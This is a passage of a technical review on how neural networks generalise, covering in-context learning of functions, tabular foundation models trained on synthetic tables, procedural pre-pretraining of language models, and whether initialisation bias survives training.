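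Linear attention solves x₁ + x₂ because it is too simple to select one axis. The ideal predictor for the training tasks would select one, because that leaves fewer coefficients to estimate. Given many noisy examples of x₁ + x₂, it would therefore wrongly estimate coefficients close to (1, 0) or (0, 1). The training coefficients can be any size, so averages of points on the two axes fill the whole plane, including (1, 1). The new task is therefore in the convex hull of the training tasks, but this cannot explain linear attention's success, since the ideal predictor fails on the same task.

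Kwon and colleagues' experiments with a small GPT-2 are more surprising than the theorem, because a full transformer could learn to choose. When the network was trained on tasks from two five-dimensional subspaces of a 20-dimensional space, its error was close to zero at every angle, provided the sequences were long enough. The training tasks also had a variance of 0.00001 in all other directions, so the test tasks were technically possible during training, but in practice the network never saw anything like them.

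Kwon and colleagues credit the success to diversity, because a model trained on one subspace failed on tasks outside it. But two subspaces also cover twice as many directions as one. In a later paper, Kwon and colleagues make a fairer comparison between a mixture of subspaces and a single distribution with the same span. The advantage they prove for the mixture is faster training. The model first learns the directions the subspaces share and then quickly learns the rest, so the advantage disappears if the subspaces share none.

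These theorems concern new tasks, but a model can still fail on new inputs. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies one layer of ordinary attention trained on inputs from a fixed set of perpendicular vectors. The model learns to find earlier examples with the same input as the query and copy their outputs. When tested on another perpendicular set, it could do no better than guessing on some queries, even when the two sets had the same span. For example, if a new vector points in the average direction of the old ones, a query with that vector makes the model attend equally to every example, so it returns the average output.

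### From coefficients to functions

Kwon and colleagues also tried to extend the span result to nonlinear functions. They trained GPT-2 on sequences that each used one of three cosine waves, with fixed frequencies and random heights, and it then did well on mixtures of all three. This seems to conflict with the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose transformer did badly on most sums of two waves after training on single waves.

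The length of the sequences may explain some of the difference. Kwon and colleagues' standard set-up uses 150 examples with inputs between 0 and 1, so copying the output of the nearest example would give a squared error of about 0.0005 even on the fastest of the three waves. GPT-2 trained on only one wave failed on the other two, so it was not interpolating in this way, but training on all three may have taught it to. The low error is therefore weak evidence that it learned to add waves together.

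Zhang and colleagues' sums were in the span of the training functions, but so was the line plus a wave that Yadlowsky and colleagues' transformer failed on. Being in the span is clearly not enough for transformers and nonlinear functions. That case was especially hard because the waves could have any frequency. The span of three fixed waves has three dimensions, so a few examples are enough to find the right combination. The span of waves of every frequency has infinitely many dimensions, and a great many combinations will fit any list of examples.

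## Whether training on synthetic functions carries over to real data

In the experiments described so far, researchers usually tested models on functions they had invented, so they could say how the test functions differed from the training functions. This is much harder with real data. For example, nobody knows exactly which function connects a patient's blood tests to a diagnosis, or whether a given training mixture contains anything like it.

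The clearest evidence comes from models that make predictions about tables, in which each row is a case, such as a patient, and each column is a measurement. Some of the best of these models were trained only on artificial tables made by a synthetic task generator, which papers on tabular models call a prior.

### How a model trained on artificial tables predicts real ones

The best-known models of this kind belong to the TabPFN family (PFN stands for prior-data fitted network). Prior Labs (2026), in *TabPFN-3*, describes how its generator builds a table:

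1. It chooses the number of rows and columns at random.
2. It draws a random causal graph, which is a set of variables with arrows showing which variables affect which.
3. For each row, it gives random values to the variables that have no incoming arrows. It then computes the other variables from the ones that affect them, using a variety of functions and adding noise.
4. It picks some variables as the columns of the table and another as the target. The rest stay hidden.

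For example, A could be a random number, B could be A² plus noise, and C could be 1 if A + B is above 2 and 0 otherwise. If the table contains B and C but not A, the model has to predict C from B alone.

During training, a transformer learns to predict missing targets in many such tables. To use the trained model on a real table, a person gives it the labelled rows and the rows that need predictions. The model fills in the missing targets in one pass by in-context learning, much as Garg and colleagues' transformer did with linear functions. In theory, the model approximates the ideal predictor for tables from the generator. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) gives the same account of more recent models trained on artificial tables.

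TabPFN-3 appeared in May 2026. Prior Labs tested it on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets, where it outperformed every other single model. It won more than 80 per cent of its comparisons with tuned versions of the leading tree-based methods, and 56 per cent against AutoGluon, which combined many models over four hours. Its Elo rating was also 72 points higher than that of an earlier TabPFN that had some extra training on real tables, a lead that corresponds to winning about 60 per cent of comparisons.

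Other models soon overtook TabPFN-3. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that its successor set a new record in September 2026. By the end of October, TabPFN-3's rating of 1,626 was 50 points below that of the model in 11th place (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *TabAbax*). In November, *Mitra-v2* (Kong, 2026) reported that an Amazon model led all single models on TabArena after its developers expanded the mix of synthetic training data.

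These models cannot have memorised the answers to real problems if they trained only on synthetic tables. This is an advantage over language models such as Claude, which could supply missing labels for famous datasets from memory. *Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions* (Huang, 2026) used Google's TabFM, which also trained on synthetic tables, to predict changes in companies' earnings. TabFM was more accurate than a fine-tuned language model and several tree-based models, although this was only one task. *TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026) compared models on 94 biomedical datasets and found that models of this type did best as a group, but that tree-based models and tuned neural networks remained highly competitive.

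### Whether the generator covered the real tables

Training on synthetic tables clearly carries over to real ones, but it is harder to say whether the real tables were outside the training mixture. Very few tables are strictly outside it, because a generator that adds noise to its variables could produce almost any set of numbers. However, Yadlowsky and colleagues' transformers failed on waves that were possible but extremely rare in training, so the practical test is whether the generator often produces similar tables.

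TabPFN's development suggests that this kind of coverage matters. TabPFN-2.5 did well on most wave-like data but poorly on fast oscillations. TabPFN-3 did better on these after Prior Labs improved the wave functions in its generator. The company also added tables with spatial patterns, tables with rows collected over time, and tasks that require predictions outside the range of the examples. For TabPFN-3.5, it tuned the generator towards wide tables, grouped rows, and columns with many categories.

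TabPFN-3 may never have trained on a real table, but its developers knew what real tables look like and which ones had caused problems. Its success is therefore good evidence that a generator can cover much of the variety in real tables, but weaker evidence that a model can handle tables unlike any its generator produces.

### Training on one generator and testing on another

Researchers can test coverage more directly by training a model on tables from one generator and testing it on tables from another. Zhang, Maddix and colleagues (2025) did this in *MITRA* while developing Amazon's first Mitra model. One of their six generators used causal graphs, and the other five used methods based on decision trees. The team fitted four of these five methods to random data and then used them to label new random inputs. For the fifth, a type of random forest, they chose the trees' thresholds at random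 instead of fitting them. All five produce functions with sudden jumps, because a decision tree's output changes only when an input crosses a threshold.

The table shows the results for the causal graphs and the four fitted methods, along with ROC-AUC scores on real datasets. With two classes, ROC-AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random member of the positive class above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

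| Trained on | Causal graphs | Extra trees | Gradient boosting | Decision trees | Random forests | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 0.830 | 0.751 | 0.892 | 0.876 | 0.708 | 0.857 |
| Extra trees | 0.805 | 0.871 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 0.766 | 0.847 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.805 | 0.800 | 0.971 | 0.916 | 0.745 | 0.843 |
| Decision trees | 0.796 | 0.866 | 0.940 | 0.951 | 0.768 | 0.839 |
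| Random forests | 0.804 | 0.814 | 0.917 | 0.905 | 0.761 | 0.831 |

The model trained on causal graphs scored 0.751 on data from extra trees (groups of decision trees with partly random thresholds), while the model trained on extra trees scored 0.871. This large gap shows that the causal graphs did not cover the extra-trees data well.

The same model scored lowest on random forests, at 0.708, mostly because random-forest data were hard for every model. The specialist trained on random forests reached only 0.761, and the models trained on extra trees and decision trees did slightly better than the specialist.

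The gaps also depend on the direction of transfer. Models trained on tree-based data lost only 0.025 to 0.034 on causal-graph data, compared with the specialist, while the model trained on causal graphs lost 0.053 to 0.120 on the four kinds of tree-based data. That model still did best on real data, so its weakness on artificial trees mattered less there than one might expect. All five models scored within 0.026 of each other on the real datasets, even though their training tables came from different kinds of function.

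### How to choose a mixture

Zhang and colleagues used these results to decide which generators to combine. They looked for three properties:

- performance, meaning that a model trained on this generator alone does well on real data
- diversity, meaning that even a model trained on this generator finds its data hard to predict
- distinctiveness, meaning that models trained on the generators already in the mixture do badly on its data

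To measure distinctiveness, they take the highest score that any model trained on a generator in the mixture achieves on the new generator's data. The lower this score, the more the new generator should add.

The mixture started with causal graphs, which performed best on real data. Random forests were the most distinctive addition, with a score of 0.708 (lower is more distinctive), but they performed worst on real data. Extra trees were the next most distinctive, at 0.751, and performed better on real data than random forests. With extra trees in the mixture, gradient boosting scored 0.938 and decision trees scored 0.948, which slightly favours gradient boosting.

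Low scores are a poor measure of diversity and distinctiveness because noise can also cause them. If a generator chose every label by tossing a coin, every model would score about 0.5 on its data. The generator would seem extremely diverse and distinctive, although there would be nothing to learn from its data. Only the test on real data would rule out such a generator.

A better measure is how far the models already in the mixture fall short of the specialist. This gap is zero for coin tosses. When the mixture starts with causal graphs, the gap is largest for extra trees, at 0.120. Once extra trees are added, the gap is 0.033 for gradient boosting, 0.003 for decision trees and below zero for random forests. This measure selects extra trees and then gradient boosting without using any real data, and suggests that adding more would help little.

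The experiments on real data agree. Zhang and colleagues trained models on different combinations and compared them on TabRepo, a collection of real datasets:

| Training mixture | Elo rating | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 1,000 | 0.857 |
| Causal graphs and extra trees | 1,063 | 0.866 |
| Causal graphs, extra trees and gradient boosting | 1,076 | 0.870 |
| All six generators | 1,062 | 0.868 |

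Three generators did slightly better than six. Zhang and colleagues still used all six for Mitra, partly to include a fuller range of tree-based functions and partly because the larger mixture worked better when the model had few examples.

TabRepo was used both to help choose Mitra's training mixture and to evaluate Mitra, so the results there are not fully independent. But Mitra also came first on two other benchmarks. For these results, it was trained further on the examples in each real dataset. When the models only read the examples, Mitra had the same average ROC-AUC as TabPFNv2, 0.891, and a somewhat lower Elo rating.

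That result is still impressive, because Mitra's training tables had at most 16 columns. Some of the real tables had hundreds, which put them outside the training distribution in this respect. The architecture mattered too. A version of Mitra that treated each row as a single item, instead of handling every cell separately, reached only 0.869 after training on the same mixture.

### Combining function families within a dataset

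In *Shaping the Prior*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) compared generators of artificial tables while keeping everything else fixed. They work at Lexsi Labs, which developed a generator called O'Prior. In each run, they trained the same small transformer on 40,000 tables, then tested it on 52 real classification tasks, 21 from TabArena and 31 from OpenML-CC18.

O'Prior generates tables from five families of functions, including small neural networks, decision trees and Gaussian processes. Each table uses one family in the basic form but can use several in the hybrid form, with one function's output serving as another's input. O'Prior can add realistic flaws, such as missing values, outliers and incorrect labels. It can also make the rows that need predictions differ from the examples, for instance by adding a column that is informative in the examples but misleading in those rows.

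| Generator | TabArena | OpenML-CC18 |
|---|---|---|
| First TabPFN | 0.576 | 0.519 |
| TabICL-v2, a recent alternative | 0.791 | 0.724 |
| Basic | 0.788 | 0.741 |
| Basic with strong flaws | 0.832 | 0.813 |
| Hybrid | 0.834 | 0.823 |
| Basic and hybrid | 0.832 | 0.831 |
| Basic and hybrid with strong flaws | 0.830 | 0.801 |
| Basic and hybrid with shifts | 0.819 | 0.806 |
| All of these, with gradually rising difficulty | 0.819 | 0.825 |

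The hybrid tables raised the TabArena score a great deal, from 0.788 to 0.834, even though the families of functions were the same. This resembles the benefit of training on sums of waves as well as single ones. Real tables may well mix different kinds of relationship, and the basic generator rarely produces such mixtures for a model to learn from.

More variation did not always help. Adding strong flaws to the basic tables raised both scores, but adding them to the mixture of basic and hybrid tables lowered both. Adding shifts to that mixture or using everything together also lowered both scores.

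Bouadi and colleagues found that realistic flaws alone and hybrid tables alone gave almost the same score on TabArena, and that using both gave no further improvement. They conclude that function families and flaws contribute separately and are not interchangeable, but these results are evidence against this, at least for a model with this much training. They suggest that 40,000 tables were too few for the model to benefit from so much variety. This is plausible, since Mitra kept improving until it had trained on about 37 million tables, but they did not test it.

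The short training also affects the comparison with older generators. In *Towards Evaluating Data Priors for Tabular Foundation Models*, Türkmen, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of small transformer on 250,000 tables from each of 11 generators. They updated the weights after every table, making 250,000 updates, compared with 10,000 in Bouadi and colleagues' experiment. On 16 tasks from TabArena, the transformers trained on two versions of the first TabPFN generator scored 0.852 and 0.857.

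The test tasks differed, but this is still a large difference from 0.576. A score of 0.519 on OpenML-CC18 is also barely better than guessing, which suggests that Bouadi and colleagues' model had hardly begun to learn from the examples. Their results may therefore show how quickly a model learns from each generator rather than how good it ends up. In Türkmen and colleagues' comparison, all nine synthetic generators scored between 0.833 and 0.866, and none was best on every dataset.

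### Training on real tables

Training on real tables gave different results depending on how the target column was chosen. Türkmen and colleagues tested two generators that built tasks from public datasets, after removing any that duplicated the test data. One always asked the model to predict the column that the dataset's creators had chosen as the target. It scored 0.781, the worst result of the 11. The other picked a random column as the target each time and scored 0.844.

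The difference probably comes from task diversity, meaning the number of different tasks. Türkmen and colleagues had a limited number of real datasets, so with fixed targets the model practised similar problems repeatedly. This is similar to training on a fixed list of linear functions, as Raventós and colleagues did. Random targets turn each dataset into many tasks.

Türkmen and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Ma and colleagues, which found that a model can learn to generalise from a single real table if the training tasks use different targets and sets of columns. A table with 20 columns allows 20 choices of target and, for each, 2¹⁹ − 1 non-empty sets of other columns, which gives about 10.5 million tasks. These tasks overlap heavily because they all describe the same rows, so they are much less varied than 10.5 million unrelated tasks would be.

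If the result holds up, it is difficult to explain by coverage alone, because one table can hardly contain all the kinds of relationship found in other real tables. The model may instead learn a fairly general procedure that works on many tables, such as giving similar rows similar predictions.

Another result from Türkmen and colleagues also suggests that the training tables need not look like real ones. They compared summary statistics of each generator's tables with those of the real datasets. A generator that labelled points according to their nearest neighbours was among the least realistic by this measure, but it still scored 0.846, slightly more than real tables with random targets did. The statistics may have missed whatever matters most, but the generator didn't need to match real data on them to score this well.

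### Predictions for a different population

Even if the generator covers a real table, the examples may come from one population and the rows that need predictions from another. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine models under such distribution shifts in July 2026. They used three real datasets:

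- For voter turnout in the United States, the examples came from outside the South and the shifted test rows from the South.
- For high levels of lead in children's blood, the two groups differed in household poverty.
- For the repayment of home loans, they differed in how common each outcome was.

The gap between each model's ROC-AUC on new rows from the original population and its ROC-AUC on the shifted population ranged from 0.003 to 0.060. It was generally largest for the lead data and smallest for the voting data. Models that did better on the original population also tended to do better on the shifted one. TabPFN-3 also did worse on the shifted population, even though its generator includes tasks with distribution shifts.

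A gap does not necessarily mean that a model has failed, because high lead levels might be harder to predict in one group of households than in another. Even the best possible predictor would then do worse on the harder group. Loza and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by giving the models examples from the shifted population and checking how much accuracy they regained.

Loza and colleagues also conclude that training on real data does not make models more robust, but their comparison cannot support this. They classify TabPFN-3 and TabFM as models trained on real data. However, Prior Labs says that TabPFN-3 was trained only on synthetic data, and Loza and colleagues themselves describe TabFM as trained on synthetic datasets. Their results do show that several leading models remain sensitive to a change in population.

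### From abstract sequences to language

Artificial tables have the same form as real ones. Some researchers have tested transfer between much less similar kinds of data, by training language models first on sequences of meaningless symbols and then on text. Unlike TabPFN, these models still have to learn from a great deal of real data, so the first stage can only give them a better starting point. If it does, it has given the network a useful inductive bias for learning language.

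In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) generated the sequences with simple algorithms. In one task, called Set, the model is given a list of symbols and must repeat it without duplicates, so that 1 2 2 becomes 1 2. Other tasks include sorting a list, combining two lists without duplicates, and continuing a string of balanced brackets.

Jiang and colleagues first tested small transformers on individual skills. One was finding the value that belonged to a given marker among 30 pairs. Training first on sequences of brackets raised accuracy from about 10 to 98 per cent. Other sequences helped with other skills, such as addition. The benefit disappeared when they shuffled the symbols in the sequences, so it depended on their structure and not just on extra training.

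They then trained larger models on ordinary text, computer code and mathematics. After a brief first stage of abstract sequences, the models needed less real data to reach the same training loss:

| Real data | Share of the real data needed |
|---|---|
| Web text | 55 per cent |
| Computer code | 67 per cent |
| Mathematics | 86 per cent |

For web text, the first stage used only 2.1 million tokens of abstract data and reduced the amount of text needed by about 295 million tokens. Adding more abstract data did not always help.

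Jiang and colleagues also mixed Set with the task of combining two lists, keeping the total number of abstract tokens fixed. Many mixtures gave better results on text and code than either task alone. The test covered only two tasks, but it suggests that variety can help even when the final data look nothing like the training sequences.

### Sequences from random neural networks

That experiment used a handful of fixed algorithms as tasks. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used a far more varied source, neural cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its neighbours. In a neural cellular automaton, a neural network computes the next state.

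Lee and colleagues used a grid of 12 by 12 cells, each with ten possible states. For every sequence, they drew a new small network with random weights and a random starting grid, then recorded how the grid changed. They turned each block of four cells into one token. A sequence of 2,048 tokens shows about 54 successive grids.

The model has to work out the hidden rule from the earlier grids to predict the next one, so every sequence is a new in-context task drawn from a network's prior over functions. Random ReLU networks usually compute simple functions, so many of their grids would probably be too predictable to be useful. Lee and colleagues therefore kept only sequences that a standard compression program could not shrink to less than half their size.

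They trained models with 400 million to 3 billion weights on 164 million of these tokens, then on text, code or mathematics. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, was generally 4 to 6 per cent lower than in models trained without the first stage. Training also reached the same perplexity up to 1.6 times as fast. Improvements on reasoning tests were mostly modest. For example, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent when the model had 32 attempts at each.

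Training first on automata also worked better than training first on real text. Lee and colleagues gave another model 1.6 billion tokens of text before the main training, almost ten times the amount of automaton data, but the model trained on automata still ended with a perplexity about 5 per cent lower. They suggest that text contains many local patterns that a model can pick up without learning anything more general, whereas it has to infer a new rule for each automaton.

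The best level of complexity depended on the real data. Web text benefited most from the least compressible automata, and code from moderately compressible ones. Code is more compressible than web text, so the generator worked best when its compressibility roughly matched that of the data. Although the automata contain no English sentences or computer programs, they may cover some of the operations needed to predict them.

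Lee and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the attention layers, which move information between positions in a sequence. Resetting these layers to random values after the first stage reduced the benefit more than resetting any others. For web text, resetting the layers that process each position separately even helped. Jiang and colleagues found that those layers carried more of the benefit than attention for natural language, although they agreed that attention mattered most for code. The two studies used different abstract data, which may explain the disagreement.

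### What the abstract sequences teach

Earlier researchers had suggested that training on balanced brackets teaches a model something like grammar, because both brackets and sentences have nested structure. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues tested this idea on larger models and more text than before in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (September 2026).

The models had between 500 million and 7 billion weights. Most trained for 500 steps on abstract sequences and then on 21 billion tokens from one of four mixtures of text, code and mathematics. The main abstract task used several types of bracket that could overlap. As a control, other models spent the first 500 steps on additional real data.

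Models trained on brackets before text scored higher on ten language benchmarks in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and text mixture. The average gain was 0.8 points for the smallest models, 1.4 for models with 1 billion weights and 1.3 for models with 3 billion. Extra real data made almost no difference, so longer training cannot explain the gain.

The benefit lasted when they trained models with 3 billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens. On one text mixture, the model trained first on brackets scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while the ordinary model scored 62.0 after 84 billion. The bracket stage therefore saved at least 21 billion tokens of training, and it used about 1 per cent as much compute as the full run. With 7 billion weights, the average gain fell to 0.6 points but was positive at every stage of training they measured.

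Yamaguchi and colleagues found little sign that the models had learned grammar from the brackets. Scores on a grammar test often rose slightly, but the gain exceeded the variation between checkpoints in only one of the 12 combinations. Retrieval, measured by how well the models could repeat a list of nouns from earlier in a text, improved in all 12 combinations, and in seven of them by more than the variation between checkpoints. The researchers conclude that the abstract sequences teach a model to find information far back in its input.

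They also compared four abstract tasks on models with 3 billion weights. The table gives the average change across the four text mixtures, and a negative number in the last column means better retrieval.

| First stage | Benchmarks | Grammar test | Retrieval loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping brackets | +1.3 | +0.5 | −0.063 |
| Brackets with markers | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.044 |
| Neural cellular automata | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.082 |
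| Set (removing duplicates) | −7.2 | −2.3 | +0.587 |

Cellular automata have no nested grammar, yet they worked about as well as brackets. This supports the retrieval explanation, because a model has to look up the neighbouring cells in the previous grid to predict the next one. But the grammar scores in the table also rise and fall with the benchmark scores, so this comparison alone cannot rule out grammar.

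Better retrieval does not fully explain the higher benchmark scores either. In the longer runs, benchmark scores improved at all 14 points where Yamaguchi and colleagues measured them, but retrieval improved at only ten. With one of the text mixtures, training on brackets improved retrieval in the 3-billion-weight model without raising its average benchmark score. Most of these results also come from a single training run each.

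The poor result for Set is especially puzzling because Set was one of the best tasks in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that a model can remove duplicates by tracking which symbols have appeared, without finding any particular position. But Jiang and colleagues found that training on Set did improve retrieval. When they kept only the attention layers from a small model trained on Set, accuracy at finding the right value rose from 11 to 89 per cent. When they kept the whole model, it reached only 19 per cent, so the other layers seem to have interfered.

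Yamaguchi and colleagues kept the whole model after the first stage, which used about a billion abstract tokens. That is several hundred times the 2 to 4 million that worked well for Jiang and colleagues. A model trained for this long to remove duplicates may become too specialised to adapt well to text. Researchers could check this by repeating the experiment with a shorter first stage, or by keeping only the attention layers.

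## Whether the bias of an untrained network survives training

Yamaguchi and colleagues trained language models on brackets for 500 steps, and the benefit lasted through training on tens of billions of tokens of text. A network's starting weights can therefore affect the result of training. Most networks start from random weights, though. Does any of the bias they have before training remain afterward?

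Whether the initial bias survives training depends on what "initial bias" means. It can refer to the starting weights, including their overall size and the particular random draw, or to the architecture's map from weights to functions, written N(θ) in the formula for P(f). The prior P(f) depends on both, but training changes only the weights. For example, if a network with two weights, a and b, computes f(x) = abx, training can erase all trace of the starting values of a and b, but the network will still compute a straight line through the origin.

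Large networks can represent almost any function, so their architecture rarely rules functions out this strictly. The architecture can still make some functions easier to reach than others throughout training.

### Test accuracy and the size of the starting weights

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained ResNets (convolutional networks with residual connections) to sort the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes. They multiplied the random starting weights by a scale between 0.1 and 2.5, where 1 corresponds to a common default. The main experiment covered 25 scales, five training methods and five batch sizes, with ten seeds for each combination, for a total of 6,250 networks.

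One method was stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small batch of examples to estimate how each weight affects the error, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. Another was Adam, which also adjusts each weight's step size according to that weight's recent gradients. The learning rate, which multiplies every step, started at 0.001, a slow setting for SGD. Training lasted 300 epochs, or passes through the 40,000 training photographs. The table gives the test accuracy of a nine-layer ResNet with batches of 128.

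| Scale of the starting weights | Slow SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85.0% | 86.9% |
| 0.5 | 72.7% | 87.9% |
| 1.0 | 67.5% | 87.6% |
| 1.8 | 62.0% | 86.1% |
| 2.5 | 58.6% | 84.5% |

With SGD, the networks fitted at least 99.5 per cent of the training photographs at every scale, but their accuracy on new photographs varied by 26.5 points. With Adam, it varied by only 4.3 points across all 25 scales.

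Das and colleagues tested each network at the epoch with the lowest error on a separate validation set, and this epoch varied from run to run. That choice does not explain the contrast between SGD and Adam, because after all 300 epochs the gap in validation accuracy between the smallest and largest scales was about 24 points with SGD and 2 points with Adam.

Training for longer at the same learning rate barely reduced the spread. With batches of 16, the spread for SGD was 22.8 points after 300 epochs and 21.9 after 5,000, although the longer experiment used only one seed. A penalty on large weights reduced the spread much more when the learning rate was high enough. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.01, it fell to 0.3 points.

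A standard, well-tuned recipe for SGD removed the gap. It used a learning rate of 0.1, momentum (which carries part of each step into the next), a small penalty on large weights, and randomly flipped and shifted copies of the photographs. With batches of 128, networks scored 94.2 per cent whether they started with the smallest or the largest weights. Das and colleagues tested only those two scales with this recipe, but slow SGD had done steadily worse as the scale rose, so a large dip between the two seems unlikely.

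### How long forgetting takes

The network f(x) = abx helps to explain why slow training remembers its starting point. Let g be the rate at which the error changes with the product ab, and let η be the learning rate. The gradient is gb for the weight a and ga for the weight b, so one step of SGD gives

a′ = a − ηgb and b′ = b − ηga.

Now let D = a² − b², which measures how unequal the two weights are. Squaring and subtracting cancels the terms in η and leaves

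D′ = (1 − η²g²)D.

If η is 0.001 and g is 1, each step reduces D by one part in a million. With infinitely small steps, D would never change. If the correct product is 1 and the weights start out positive, a network that starts with D = 0 ends at a = b = 1, while one that starts with D = 3.75 ends at a = 2 and b = ½.

Random batches make D shrink, because g varies from batch to batch even when it is zero on average. The variance of g is proportional to 1/B for batches of B examples, so D shrinks at a rate proportional to η²/B per step. A penalty of strength λ on large weights also shrinks D, by a fraction of about 2ηλ per step. Adam scales the steps for a and b separately, so the terms in η no longer cancel, and D changes in proportion to η instead of η².

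Adding these effects up over K steps gives Das and colleagues' three time scales of forgetting:

- Kη²/B for SGD
- Kηλ for a penalty on large weights
- Kη for Adam

A network should begin to forget when one of these reaches about 1. The table compares the first with the measured spread for SGD without a penalty. The calculation ignores the gradual lowering of the learning rate during the 300-epoch runs.

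| Batch size | Learning rate | Epochs | Kη²/B | Spread in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 points |
| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.05 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.07 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.8 | 21.9 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 300 | 470 | 4.5 |

The spread falls as Kη²/B rises, with one small exception, although several of these rows come from a single seed. Because the formula squares the learning rate, raising it tenfold makes each step count a hundred times as much. This explains why 300 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01 can erase more than 5,000 epochs at 0.001 do.

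The time scale for the penalty also predicts the spread fairly well. Two experiments with batches of 128 both had a Kηλ of 0.94, one with a high learning rate and a weak penalty, the other with a low learning rate and a strong penalty. Their spreads were similar, at 17.4 and 18.5 points. When Kηλ rose to 4.7, the spread dropped to 0.9 points.

Das and colleagues offer the time scales as a way of organising their results, not as a theorem about ResNets. The two-weight example shows how trained weights can depend on their starting values, but the networks that end at (1, 1) and (2, ½) compute exactly the same function, f(x) = x. The example therefore doesn't explain why this dependence should make a ResNet lose 26 points on new photographs.

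### Why architecture still matters when the scale is forgotten

Das and colleagues conclude that the preference for simple functions that matters in practice comes from the accumulated effects of training, not from the architecture's map from weights to functions. Their experiments do not support a conclusion this strong, because the main experiment changed the size of the starting weights while every network had the same map.

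Changing the scale may not have altered the prior over functions much, because these ResNets use batch normalisation, which cancels the effect of weight size much as layer normalisation does. Networks with a scale of 2.5 therefore start with much the same range of functions as those with 0.1, apart from the size of their final outputs.

The scale does affect how quickly such a network learns. If the weights are c times larger but the output is the same, the gradient is c times smaller, so each step is c² times smaller relative to the weights. Between scales of 0.1 and 2.5, c is 25, so the relative steps are 625 times smaller. This is consistent with how long SGD took to fit the training photographs, about 11 epochs at the smallest scale and 79 at the largest.

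The poor results at large scales therefore probably come from a problem in training, not from a surviving preference for complicated functions. The problem was more obvious in deeper networks. At the largest scale, a 56-layer ResNet trained with slow SGD fitted only about 61 per cent of the training photographs and classified 47 per cent of the test photographs correctly. The tanh networks of Mingard and colleagues are a better test of whether the prior matters, because changing the scale of their weights did change which functions were likely.

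Das and colleagues also compared two architectures. A step near the output of their nine-layer ResNet keeps only the largest value of each feature across the image. They replaced this step with an average, which left the number of weights at 6.58 million. With Adam and batches of 128, the original scored between 84.5 and 87.9 per cent at five scales, and the new version between 70.3 and 74.5 per cent. The scale had little effect on either network's score, but the original scored more than 12 points higher at every scale.

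Part of this gap may come from the choice of epoch, because the averaging networks reached their lowest validation error within about seven epochs, long before they had fitted the training photographs. But the two architectures clearly still differed after training had removed the effect of the starting scale.

### Traces of the random seed

The random draw might leave a mark of its own, even when the scale of the weights stays the same. Li and colleagues, who found that untrained GPT-2 models have favourite tokens, looked for such marks in trained transformers. Their test compares two networks as follows:

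1. Give both networks the same random sequences and record the list of values that each produces in its final hidden layer.
2. Find the positions in this list that have unusually high average values in both networks.
3. For each of these positions, measure how far the networks agree about which sequences produce higher values.
4. Check whether the agreement is greater than it would be for two sets of random numbers.

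Li and colleagues trained four small LLaMA-style models on about 10 billion tokens of web text. They used the same text in the same order for every model and varied only the seed for the starting weights. When they compared each trained model with its own untrained version, the p-values ranged from 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 6 × 10⁻⁴. In comparisons with an untrained model from another seed, the p-values ranged from 0.035 to 0.43. With a threshold of 0.01, the test therefore matched every trained model to the right seed.

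A tiny p-value means that a trace is unlikely to be due to chance, but the trace can still be very small. Li and colleagues describe the correlations as weak, and they overlap with those between unrelated networks. With 10,000 random sequences, as in one of their experiments, a rank correlation of 0.02 at a single position would be three times the typical chance variation, even though it represents almost no agreement on a scale from −1 to 1.

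They also tested much larger models, including one that Meta had trained on 500 billion further tokens, mostly of computer code. Its link to the original LLaMA-2 was still detectable (p = 0.002). But this further training started from a fully trained model, so the result does not show that a random starting point would leave a trace after so much training.

There is also no evidence that these traces affect how well a model performs. They are useful mainly for finding out whether one model descends from another.

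### Complexity before and after training

The complexity of a random network's function depends on the architecture and is similar across random seeds. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues tested whether it predicts the complexity of the function the network computes after training. They trained other networks on the photograph task that the network with no frequency preference had failed, and compared how each filled in the missing pixels. ReLU networks produced smooth areas, while sine and tanh networks with large starting weights added fine, rapidly changing patterns. Networks that computed complicated functions before training generally still did so afterwards.

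A network might end up complicated because it started that way, or because its architecture pushes it towards a certain complexity throughout training. Earlier work by Ramasinghe and colleagues favoured the first explanation. Teney and colleagues tested that explanation by starting networks from weights that already computed a complicated function.

Teney and colleagues first trained networks on high-frequency waves, then on lower-frequency waves running in a different direction. The ReLU networks initially kept some high frequencies from the first stage, but these disappeared with enough training. The architecture's bias toward simple functions persisted despite the complicated starting point. Teney and colleagues call these results preliminary, but the experiment separates the effect of the starting weights from that of the architecture more cleanly than a comparison of random networks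 can.

Tanh networks kept the high frequencies for longer. To find out why, Teney and colleagues shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. Shuffled ReLU networks went back to computing simple functions, but shuffled tanh networks kept some of their complexity, so the sizes of the weights must have stored part of it.

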